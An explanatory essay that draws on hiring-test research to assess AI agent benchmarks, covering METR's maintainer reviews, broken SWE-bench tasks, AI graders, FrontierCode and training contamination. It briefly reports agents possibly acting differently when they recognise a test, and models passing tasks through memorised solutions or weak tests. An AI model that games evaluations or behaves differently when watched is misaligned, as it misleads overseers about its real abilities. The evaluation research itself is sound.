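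The range column matters as much as the averages. A structured interview might have a validity of 0.18 at one company and 0.66 at another, partly because some employers design them more carefully than others. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer a well-built questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds, which has a lower average validity (0.38) but a higher low end (0.26). "Realistic agent benchmark" is at least as broad a label as "structured interview", so evidence that one benchmark predicts real use is only weak evidence that another does.

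Several tests of modest validity can also predict well when combined. Using the new estimates, Sackett and colleagues calculated a validity of 0.61 for six methods combined, compared with 0.66 using the old ones. Without the cognitive test it was 0.56. Combining methods helps because they measure different things and have different errors. Combining five agent benchmarks that all start from a clean folder and end with a software test would help much less.

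### The dispute over range restriction

Part of the fall in the estimates comes from newer data. The rest, including most of the fall for cognitive tests, comes from a disagreement about the rejected applicants.

Employers have performance data only for the people they hired. If they hired them for their test scores, the scores of those people are all fairly high, and the correlation with performance shrinks. This is range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those hired as a fraction of the spread among applicants, the correlation among those hired is

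r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Hiring only the top-scoring half of applicants reduces the spread of test scores to about 60% of the spread among all applicants. A test that has a correlation of 0.50 with job performance among all applicants would then have a correlation of only about 0.33 among the employees. Researchers who know both spreads can reverse the calculation to recover the 0.50.

Sackett and colleagues object to how researchers applied the formula when pooling many studies, not to the formula itself. In some studies, an employer tests applicants and measures their performance later, so both spreads may be known. In others, called concurrent studies, the employer tests people who already work there, and nobody knows how widely the original applicants' scores would have varied. Researchers typically calculated a correction from the first kind of study and applied it to all of them,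 although about 80% were concurrent.

Employees in a concurrent study were usually hired another way, such as through an interview. Their scores on the new test vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the test and the interview measure the same thing. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between different hiring methods. At that level, the spread among employees would still be at least 90% of the spread among applicants, unless the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten. The researchers concluded that in most such cases it was better not to correct for the reduced spread than to make a correction that was much too large.

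Critics replied that making no correction is also an assumption. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) report in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that the spread of scores among employees averages around 70% of the spread among applicants for cognitive tests and around 90% for personality tests, so one rule for every kind of test makes little sense. They also cite older reviews in which the two kinds of study produced about the same raw correlations, which would be odd if range restriction were serious in only one kind.

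Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, add that available evidence went unused. Most of the studies behind the new cognitive estimate used a US government test whose manual reports the spread of scores in each sample. Hunter had compared those spreads with that of the whole working population and found them much smaller. This comparison would exaggerate the reduction, because applicants for any one job are more alike than the working population, but Ones and Viswesvaran point to evidence that applicants' scores are only about 10% less spread out.

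In a reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) explained why they think settings with substantial range restriction are uncommon. But they support correcting for it where the necessary information exists.

Newer data favour the lower estimates, at least for now. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reported a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 results from four periods. They found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike as education levels rose, so comparing them with the whole population now gives too large a correction. In about three quarters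 of cases, the correction needed had become minimal.

Both sides may be partly right, since cognitive tests could have predicted performance well in the economy of the 1960s and much less well today. The debate continues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which several of the critics co-wrote.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake. Companies mostly deploy agents with high benchmark scores. Scores could correlate strongly with usefulness across all the agents of the past three years, but hardly at all among the five best, which may be only a few points apart. A buyer choosing among those five needs the correlation within that group, while somebody forecasting progress needs the one across all agents. An article that reports either one as "the" validity of the benchmark will mislead readers who need the other.

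Evaluators can often measure directly how low-scoring agents perform by giving them the same past jobs as high-scoring agents, and they pay only for the computing and grading. Employers lack this option, because no company would hire a hundred rejected applicants to improve its statistics. Psychologists have therefore had to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed, and they have argued for years over the estimate.

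### What a paid work trial adds

Some employers go further than a work sample and pay an applicant to work at the company for a few days or weeks. A work sample for a customer-support job might ask the applicant to answer five prepared letters in an hour. During a work trial, the applicant answers whatever arrives that week and has to find out which colleague knows the rules on returns. The manager can tell the applicant that the replies are too long and see within days whether they get shorter. The trial may also last long enough for a customer to complain about a careless promise the applicant made.

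A work trial adds context, colleagues, feedback and time, which are largely what testers remove from agent benchmarks. It is also expensive. If five applicants each work for a week and a colleague spends an hour a day helping each of them, the employer pays five weeks' wages and loses 25 hours of the colleague's time before hiring anyone. The employer also has to give strangers access to its systems and accept their mistakes with real customers.

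A week-long work trial also burdens applicants. People with jobs need to take leave or resign, and people with children or other offers may not be able to commit a week. Some good applicants will drop out for these reasons, so the employer compares a narrower group.

A week of real work is also an imprecise measurement. Applicants who come in different weeks face different customers. Even a cashier's speed, which is easy to count, had a reliability of only 0.80 when measured over one week, and one manager's overall impression is likely to be less reliable. Sackett and colleagues do not include work trials in their comparison, so an employer cannot use their figures to estimate how much a trial gains over a work sample.

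For an agent, the equivalent is a pilot in which it does real work for a limited time. The agent has no other job to give up, so the burden falls on the company, its staff and its customers. Several agents can work through the same week's letters in parallel, as long as only one sends its replies. But the people they work with remember earlier exchanges. A colleague who has just explained the returns policy to one agent will give the next a quicker and probably clearer answer, or lose patience. A pilot therefore compares agents less fairly the more it depends on other people.

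### Typical and maximum performance

A person on a work trial knows that the job depends on it. Hiring researchers distinguish between maximum performance (what people can do) and typical performance (what they do on an ordinary day). *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) lists three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance is an average over a longer time, without that awareness or instruction. Most real situations are somewhere in between.

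Klehe and Anderson tested the idea with a deliberately tedious task. Student volunteers imagined they worked for a computer-hardware shop and spent an hour and a half looking up competitors' prices on two real websites. The researchers had blocked the search function, so the students had to click through catalogues and tell apart monitors whose names differed by one letter. Eight of the 150 gave up, forfeiting their reward, and technical problems made the data from four more unusable.

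Among the remaining 138, motivation rose significantly under the conditions for maximum performance. Differences in effort then explained less of the difference in results, and differences in knowledge and skill explained more, as one would expect if nearly everyone tries hard when it counts. A test taken under such conditions therefore reveals little about who will keep trying when nobody is watching. Across studies that measured both, typical and maximum performance correlate at only about 0.42.

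A realistic task does not solve this problem. In a large US Army project in the 1980s, soldiers did real work, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step. Sackett and colleagues use this test as an example of maximum performance, because most soldiers would do their best for a short time while being watched.

The type of test matters too. Klehe and Latham's *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* connects typical and maximum performance with an older distinction between tests of what people usually do and tests of what they can do. In an earlier study of business students, Klehe and Latham found that structured interviews predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork. That may be one reason interviews have held up better than work samples, since most employers care about typical performance.

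The distinction between maximum and typical performance can apply to agents even if they don't feel boredom or ambition. A developer who wants a high score can use the best scaffold, set a high compute limit, refine the instructions and allow several attempts. A company that runs the same model thousands of times a day may choose a cheaper setting and allow one attempt. The published score is then a maximum, and the company gets lower performance. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is closer to what happens with people.

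Sackett and colleagues pass on hiring advice that also suits AI agents. An employer can select for maximum performance if its training, leadership and culture will bring everyday work close to people's best, and should otherwise select for typical performance. Similarly, a company can use an agent's maximum score if it intends to copy the tester's scaffold and spending limits. Otherwise, it should rerun the test with the settings it will use.

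### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Exams work for people partly because human abilities are correlated. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues collected, cognitive tests correlate at 0.38 with work samples and 0.48 with job knowledge. Ones and Viswesvaran regard cognitive ability as a main cause of both, since it helps people learn. Examiners also assume many abilities that no exam tests. Someone who passes an accountancy exam can almost certainly find a file, read a calendar and remember what the client asked for yesterday.

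Evaluators cannot safely assume that an agent that can do hard tasks can also do simple ones. METR's time horizons were far shorter for operating a screen than for software and research. Nobody would expect a programmer who can handle an hour of difficult code to struggle with a minute of clicking. One agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of writing to Alex Turner, an error that no employer would think of testing for. Evaluators therefore have to test the simple parts of a job as well as the hard ones, which is one reason a short exam cannot represent as much of an agent's work as it can of a person's.

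Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together as models improve, so a hard exam may still rank agents tolerably well. But a validity coefficient of the kind used in hiring measures only how closely test scores correlate with later performance, not how good that performance is. If every agent did exactly 30 percentage points worse in real use than on a benchmark, the correlation between the two would be a perfect 1. An employer who has to fill a post can often make do with knowing which applicant is best, but a company deciding whether any agent should act unsupervised needs to know how good the best one is.

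There are also far fewer agents than people. Suppose an evaluator compares 15 models and finds a correlation of 0.38 between benchmark scores and performance in real use. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.75, so the result is compatible with no relation and with a very strong one. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, and many share a developer, training data or methods. Estimates in hiring research draw on tens of thousands of people and are still disputed.

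Agents are clearly easier to test repeatedly than people. A person who takes a test twice remembers the first attempt, but a tester can restore an agent to its starting state and run it again. If a single measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four independent ones has a reliability of 0.8. In the earlier example, measuring the outcome four times instead of once would raise the observed correlation from 0.38 to 0.48.

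Testers can also change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same, as Kwa and colleagues did when they scrambled the file names in a search task. Messick considered studies of how scores respond to such changes among the most informative evidence about what a test measures. Studies with people require separate groups or a way to allow for practice, but studies with agents are easy enough to run routinely. An evaluator who suspects that a tidy workspace inflates scores can make it messier and compare the results.

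Repeating a test removes only the effects of chance, though. A thousand runs with a customer who never objects will measure precisely how an agent deals with such customers, but not how it handles objections. Copying an agent also makes some test errors more serious. If a hiring test misses a weakness in one of a hundred employees, the harm is mostly limited to that person's work, whereas a hundred copies of one agent all share the weakness. An employer hiring many people can accept a test that is right on average, since the good and bad surprises partly cancel out. A company that runs copies of one agent has in effect made a single hire, so it needs to look closely at how the agent fails as well as how often.

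Finally, validity evidence for agents goes out of date quickly. Steel and Fariborzi warn that many hiring estimates "have and will eventually age out", but they are writing about changes over decades, and a supplier can replace the model inside an agent overnight. Benchmark scores that predicted how well the old model worked in real use may not do so for the new one, particularly if its developer trained it on tasks similar to the benchmark's. The easiest safeguard is to keep past jobs with known outcomes, run the old and new versions on them, and check whether the version with the better benchmark score still does better work.

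## Do automatic grades agree with expert judgement of the same work?

Deciding which version of an agent did better work means judging the work. Most agent benchmarks use a program for this, which costs almost nothing per run and nearly always gives the same verdict on the same work. Scoring is the first step in Kane's chain, from performance to score, and the easiest to check, because an evaluator can give the same work to both the program and an expert and compare their verdicts. Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly for software changes. Large software projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change (add it to the official code).

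### What software tests check

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 includes a typical task from stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library. The task is to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji, since computers store many emoji as several characters. The developer who first wrote this function also wrote 26 tests for it. One checks that the function returns "hel" when given "hello" and the positions 0 and 3. Others cover Hindi text, emoji with different skin tones, and positions counted from the end. To use the task in a benchmark, a tester restores the project to its state before the change, gives the agent the written request, and runs the developer's tests, which the agent never sees, on the resulting code.

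The tests check only what the function returns for inputs their author thought of, so they miss errors on other inputs and anything that doesn't affect the output. A function can pass without any documentation, with code nobody else can follow, or with fifty lines that duplicate something elsewhere in the project. Tests can also be too strict. If one requires an exact error message, an agent that words the message differently will fail, even if nobody told it what to write.

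### METR's pilot of August 2025

METR gave 18 such tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from another large project, hypothesis. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed all the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, each from a different task, and judged that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial extra work.

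Only four of the 15 changes passed the tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had gaps in the documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that the four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task. The estimate is rough because the people who made it had not written the original code. The 11 changes that failed the tests had weak documentation, tests and formatting about as often, so passing was almost no guide to those qualities.

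The tasks were not unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what its time horizon of about one hour on METR's other tasks would predict. The rate fell to zero under expert review because the reviewers checked things the automatic grading did not.

The result of zero acceptable changes out of 15 still makes the agent's work look worse than it is. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, unlike much other software. METR used a simple scaffold, and an agent can often add missing documentation when asked. With a sample this small, the true share of acceptable changes could also have been as high as 20%.

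### What maintainers thought of 296 AI-written changes

In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, with four project maintainers as judges. Two maintained scikit-learn and one each maintained Sphinx and pytest, Python projects that together supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

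METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. It did not tell the maintainers who or what had written any change. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, the website where such reviews normally take place, and either accepted each one or asked for corrections and gave the main reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and standards can change over time. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34% ÷ 68% = 50%.

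This division assumes that the rejected human changes were good but had strict reviewers, that good AI changes face equally strict reviewers, and that bad ones are never accepted. If the maintainers also accepted one in ten bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, not 50%. The 68% is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

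The main result is large enough that these doubts don't overturn it. About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, and maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. So maintainers would have merged roughly half of the work that the benchmark counted as correct. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the result was again about half.

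The evidence shows that test scores were too high, but it is too weak to show that they also rose too fast. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the difference reversed, with acceptance rising faster than test scores.

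The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke existing code or did not solve the problem. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests and did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

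METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. METR made the study easier on the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the pilot's passing changes. However, the reviewers had to work without the automatic checks that their projects normally run, which made the study harder on everyone.

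### Full marks for doing nothing

Other benchmarks have larger errors than this. Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent that does nothing can earn the same grade as one that correctly refuses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that always returned an empty response succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%.

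Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark should have both outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that a positive grade shows that the agent really completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for designers from these two criteria. Designers should, for example, remove anything left over from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, accept different wordings of a correct answer, and investigate cases where agents fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

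Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests fast code for graphics chips, overestimated correctness by 31 percentage points because it tried too narrow a range of inputs. One common function in such code turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a test that uses only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero.

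Errors can also make scores too low. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a website's rate limit stopped agents from finishing tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and another case in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%.

The checklist advises designers to freeze the test environment and not to rely on websites that keep changing. This makes grades more trustworthy, but a benchmark like ClawBench, which uses live websites because they change, could not follow the advice and still serve its purpose.

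### Tests that reject correct solutions

Failing correct work misleads a company about what its models can do as much as passing incorrect work does. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). One reason for retiring it was that models had seen some of the problems in training. Another, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), was that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

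OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

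In some of these tasks, the tests required details the request never mentioned, or the request left out or contradicted what the tests required, so an agent could do the task well and still fail. In others, the tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agents and researcher found.

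The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what the tests checked for, or seen the original solution in training, and we can't tell which from the score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

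It traces the problem to where the tasks come from. Using real projects makes the tasks realistic, but it also brings in tests that a developer wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The developer had no reason to make those tests fair to every other solution.

METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair failures. They looked at 31 changes that the tests in SWE-bench Verified had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and disagreed with the tests on only one task. With so few tasks, though, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 19%. All 27 tasks also came from just three projects.

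Ganhotra proposes that no one publish such scores on a leaderboard without an audit trail. Publishers would have to report the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score that excludes faulty tasks. The second score would be especially useful because readers could see whether the faults affect some agents more than others.

### Can an AI model stand in for the expert?

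Having experts read every piece of work is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use a second AI model as the grader. Bavaresco (2025) compared models' judgements with people's across many datasets and found the models reliable on some tasks but not others. Agreement depended on which property of the text was being judged, how expert the human judges were, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Testers therefore need to check an AI grader against people on each new benchmark, even if it did well on an earlier one.

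OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations that ask for things a professional would hand over, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experienced people from the same occupation judge whether the AI's work or a professional's is better, without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built an automatic AI grader for these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

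GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replaces the experts with an AI grader, which makes it affordable to test every new model. The grader compares two models' work on the same task, and the firm turns the results into ratings like those of chess players. The original GDPval estimates how often an AI's work is as good as a professional's, but these ratings only compare models with one another, so an employer cannot tell from them whether a client would accept any model's work.

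A mediocre grader can be good enough for ranking models if its errors are random. If experts would prefer model A's work to model B's in 60% of comparisons, a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time would pick A in about 53% (0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34). Model A is still ahead, but a tester needs about 1,000 independent comparisons instead of 100 to distinguish that lead from luck. An AI grader may well be cheap enough for that. However, GDPval has only 220 public tasks, and repeated comparisons on the same task add less information than new ones. If the errors are systematic, such as favoring long reports, more comparisons reduce the random error but leave the bias in place.

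Research is harder to judge than most office work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% for judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%.

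The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The human figure is also uncertain. It comes from taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher. A more usual measure gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The pairs are also the clear cases, so both people and models would probably agree less on ordinary ones.

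Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how closely such proposals answer the question. Graders compare answers to the same question, so this result would be discouraging for anybody who wants to use such a model as a grader, though 18 pairs are too few to settle the matter.

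A LessWrong reader objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable a fair test. By this reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable did little reasoning and could not search the web. Better conditions might raise both figures. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks, so general progress in AI evidently does not guarantee better grading.

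### FrontierCode: experts write the criteria in advance

The coding company Cognition instead has experts set the standard once for each task, and software applies it to every agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, for which maintainers of 36 well-known open-source projects wrote 150 tasks. They spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total, but testing another agent requires no more of their time.

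The grader runs the maintainers' tests on the agent's change, along with the project's own checks for formatting and other errors. It then runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on faulty code cannot detect the fault. It also checks that the agent has not altered unrelated files. An AI model reviews the code's style and design, following the maintainer's instructions. For tasks with many good solutions, a model can also adapt the tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This prevents some unfair failures, but a model that adapts the tests too much could hide a real fault.

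Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the marks for all the criteria.

In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 usually sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The result on the screen was the same, so an ordinary test would have passed it. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker. The objection is sensible, but an agent could probably fix the problem quickly if a reviewer pointed it out. FrontierCode, like METR's study, gives no credit for work that could be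 fixed this way.

Maintainers tested their own criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and by writing a good but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it as fewer false passes in one place and fewer errors of both kinds in another. Their evidence comes from analysing agents' runs, whereas METR had maintainers review work blind. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the second version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

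Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a fault in one place, the agent should also fix the same fault in similar places nearby. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. The benchmark may therefore be stricter than maintainers usually are, which would fit the 68% acceptance rate for human changes in METR's study.

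| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop in points | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

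None of these figures measures the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score, and probably higher, because a change that clears them all can still lose marks for style.

Cognition produced these scores itself. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports an independent run of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. Attempts that would have passed score zero if the agent looked up solution material it was not allowed to use. The run still relies on Cognition's criteria, so it can show whether Cognition's test set-up inflated the scores, but not whether the criteria are sound.

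### When a ranking survives

Suppose tests overstate agent A's success rate by 25 percentage points and agent B's by 20. If A scores 70% and B scores 60%, their true rates are 45% and 40%, so A is still the better agent. If A scores only 63%, its true rate is 38% and the ranking is wrong. The ranking is correct as long as the difference between the two scores is larger than the difference between their errors, but each score is still off by its full error.

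In METR's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Differences in grading error are unlikely to overturn a lead of that size. But GPT-5 passed only one more task than Claude Opus 4 (61 against 60), and its code quality was clearly worse, so its one-task lead is not a sound basis for choosing between them. Such small differences are common on crowded leaderboards. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong because the tests missed faulty solutions.

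The two versions of FrontierCode show a similar pattern. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models in the table, 24 keep the same order from version 1.1 to 2.0. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra remain the top two, but SWE-2 falls from third place to sixth, and the models' scores drop by 9 to 27 points. The tasks changed along with the grading, so stricter criteria may explain only part of these differences.

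Automatic grades are therefore most useful for choosing which agents to try and for checking whether a new version of an agent has become much worse. They also work well for filtering changes before human review, because maintainers rarely wanted a change that had failed the tests. A team that wants to know how many changes its staff will have to correct needs to know what share of passing changes its own reviewers accept, which it can estimate by reviewing a random sample. If it plans to merge changes without any review, it also needs to know what was wrong with the rejected ones, because clumsy code slows later work, while a change that breaks other code can do damage the same day.

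Staff at the research organisation Epoch AI have graded models on the staff's own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, and that grading took more work than it does for most benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A manager who had seen only the index would have known which models to try first, but not that their work would fall short of that standard.

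## What happens when agents are trained on tests or recognise them?

Even if a grader agreed perfectly with experts, a test score could be a poor guide to how an agent works for a customer. Developers may have trained the model on the test's tasks, perhaps without meaning to, or a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

### How a benchmark becomes training material

A benchmark uses the same tasks to test successive models, which gives the tasks time to spread. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes were already online, in public projects, before the benchmark existed. AI companies train models on huge amounts of public text and code to predict how each passage continues, so a model trained on a fix may be able to reproduce it later. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

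Companies can also train on such tasks deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to act more often as it did in the high-scoring attempts. This needs a clear instruction, an environment that resets and an automatic grader, which also make an agent test easy to repeat. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise. Developers don't need the benchmark's own tasks, since they can make thousands of similar ones. Kwa argues that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, testers would have to build more realistic settings than the AI companies use for training, which he thinks is hard.

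Suppose a model has had such training and now passes the login task from Anthropic's guide. It may have only memorised the repair, in which case it would fail on a login fault it had never seen. Or it may have learned the format of such tasks, including that the fault usually lies in one or two files, that hidden tests will check the result, and that it should leave existing names alone. This helps with new tasks of the same kind, but not with a customer who writes only that logging in "feels odd". Or the model may have become better at finding and repairing faults, which is what a buyer hopes for.

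Testers cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent has memorised the tasks, become skilled at the format or gained the wider ability. They can detect memorisation by writing new tasks of the same kind. To distinguish skill at the format from the wider ability, they also have to change the format, for example by making the request vaguer or having a person judge the result. Both changes cost money, and using a human judge means giving up automatic grading.

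### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, roughly three percentage points above the best score at the time.

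But models were passing some tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involved the software Django, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that nothing in the request asked for or pointed to. The model got the name from memory. In its written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, it recalled that Django had gained this parameter in about version 4.1.

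OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out what they remembered. Another model rated the answers and checked, in the worst cases, that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

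This is good evidence that the material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much memory raised any model's score. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many tasks were affected, and a model that can recite a repair under persistent questioning may not use it when working normally. OpenAI does report that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. Faulty tests increase this advantage, because an agent that has seen the repair can meet hidden requirements that a more skilled agent that hasn't would miss. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure in training, so it stopped reporting them and asked other developers to stop too.

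### Secret tasks, fresh tasks and private code

The simplest precaution is to stop agents from looking up the answer during the test. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. This prevents what the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination, in which an agent uses information it would not have in the setting the test imitates. These measures don't remove what the model learned in training, and blocking the network also takes away the search engine a programmer would use.

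Testers can keep the tasks secret. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, and Cognition already withholds the tasks in FrontierCode. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public, and a secret benchmark with as many faults might go uncorrected for years. Tasks are also hard to keep secret from developers. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so every test sends the tasks to the company that might train on them, and the tester has to trust its promise not to. Even without the tasks themselves, a developer that knows roughly what they look like can train on imitations.

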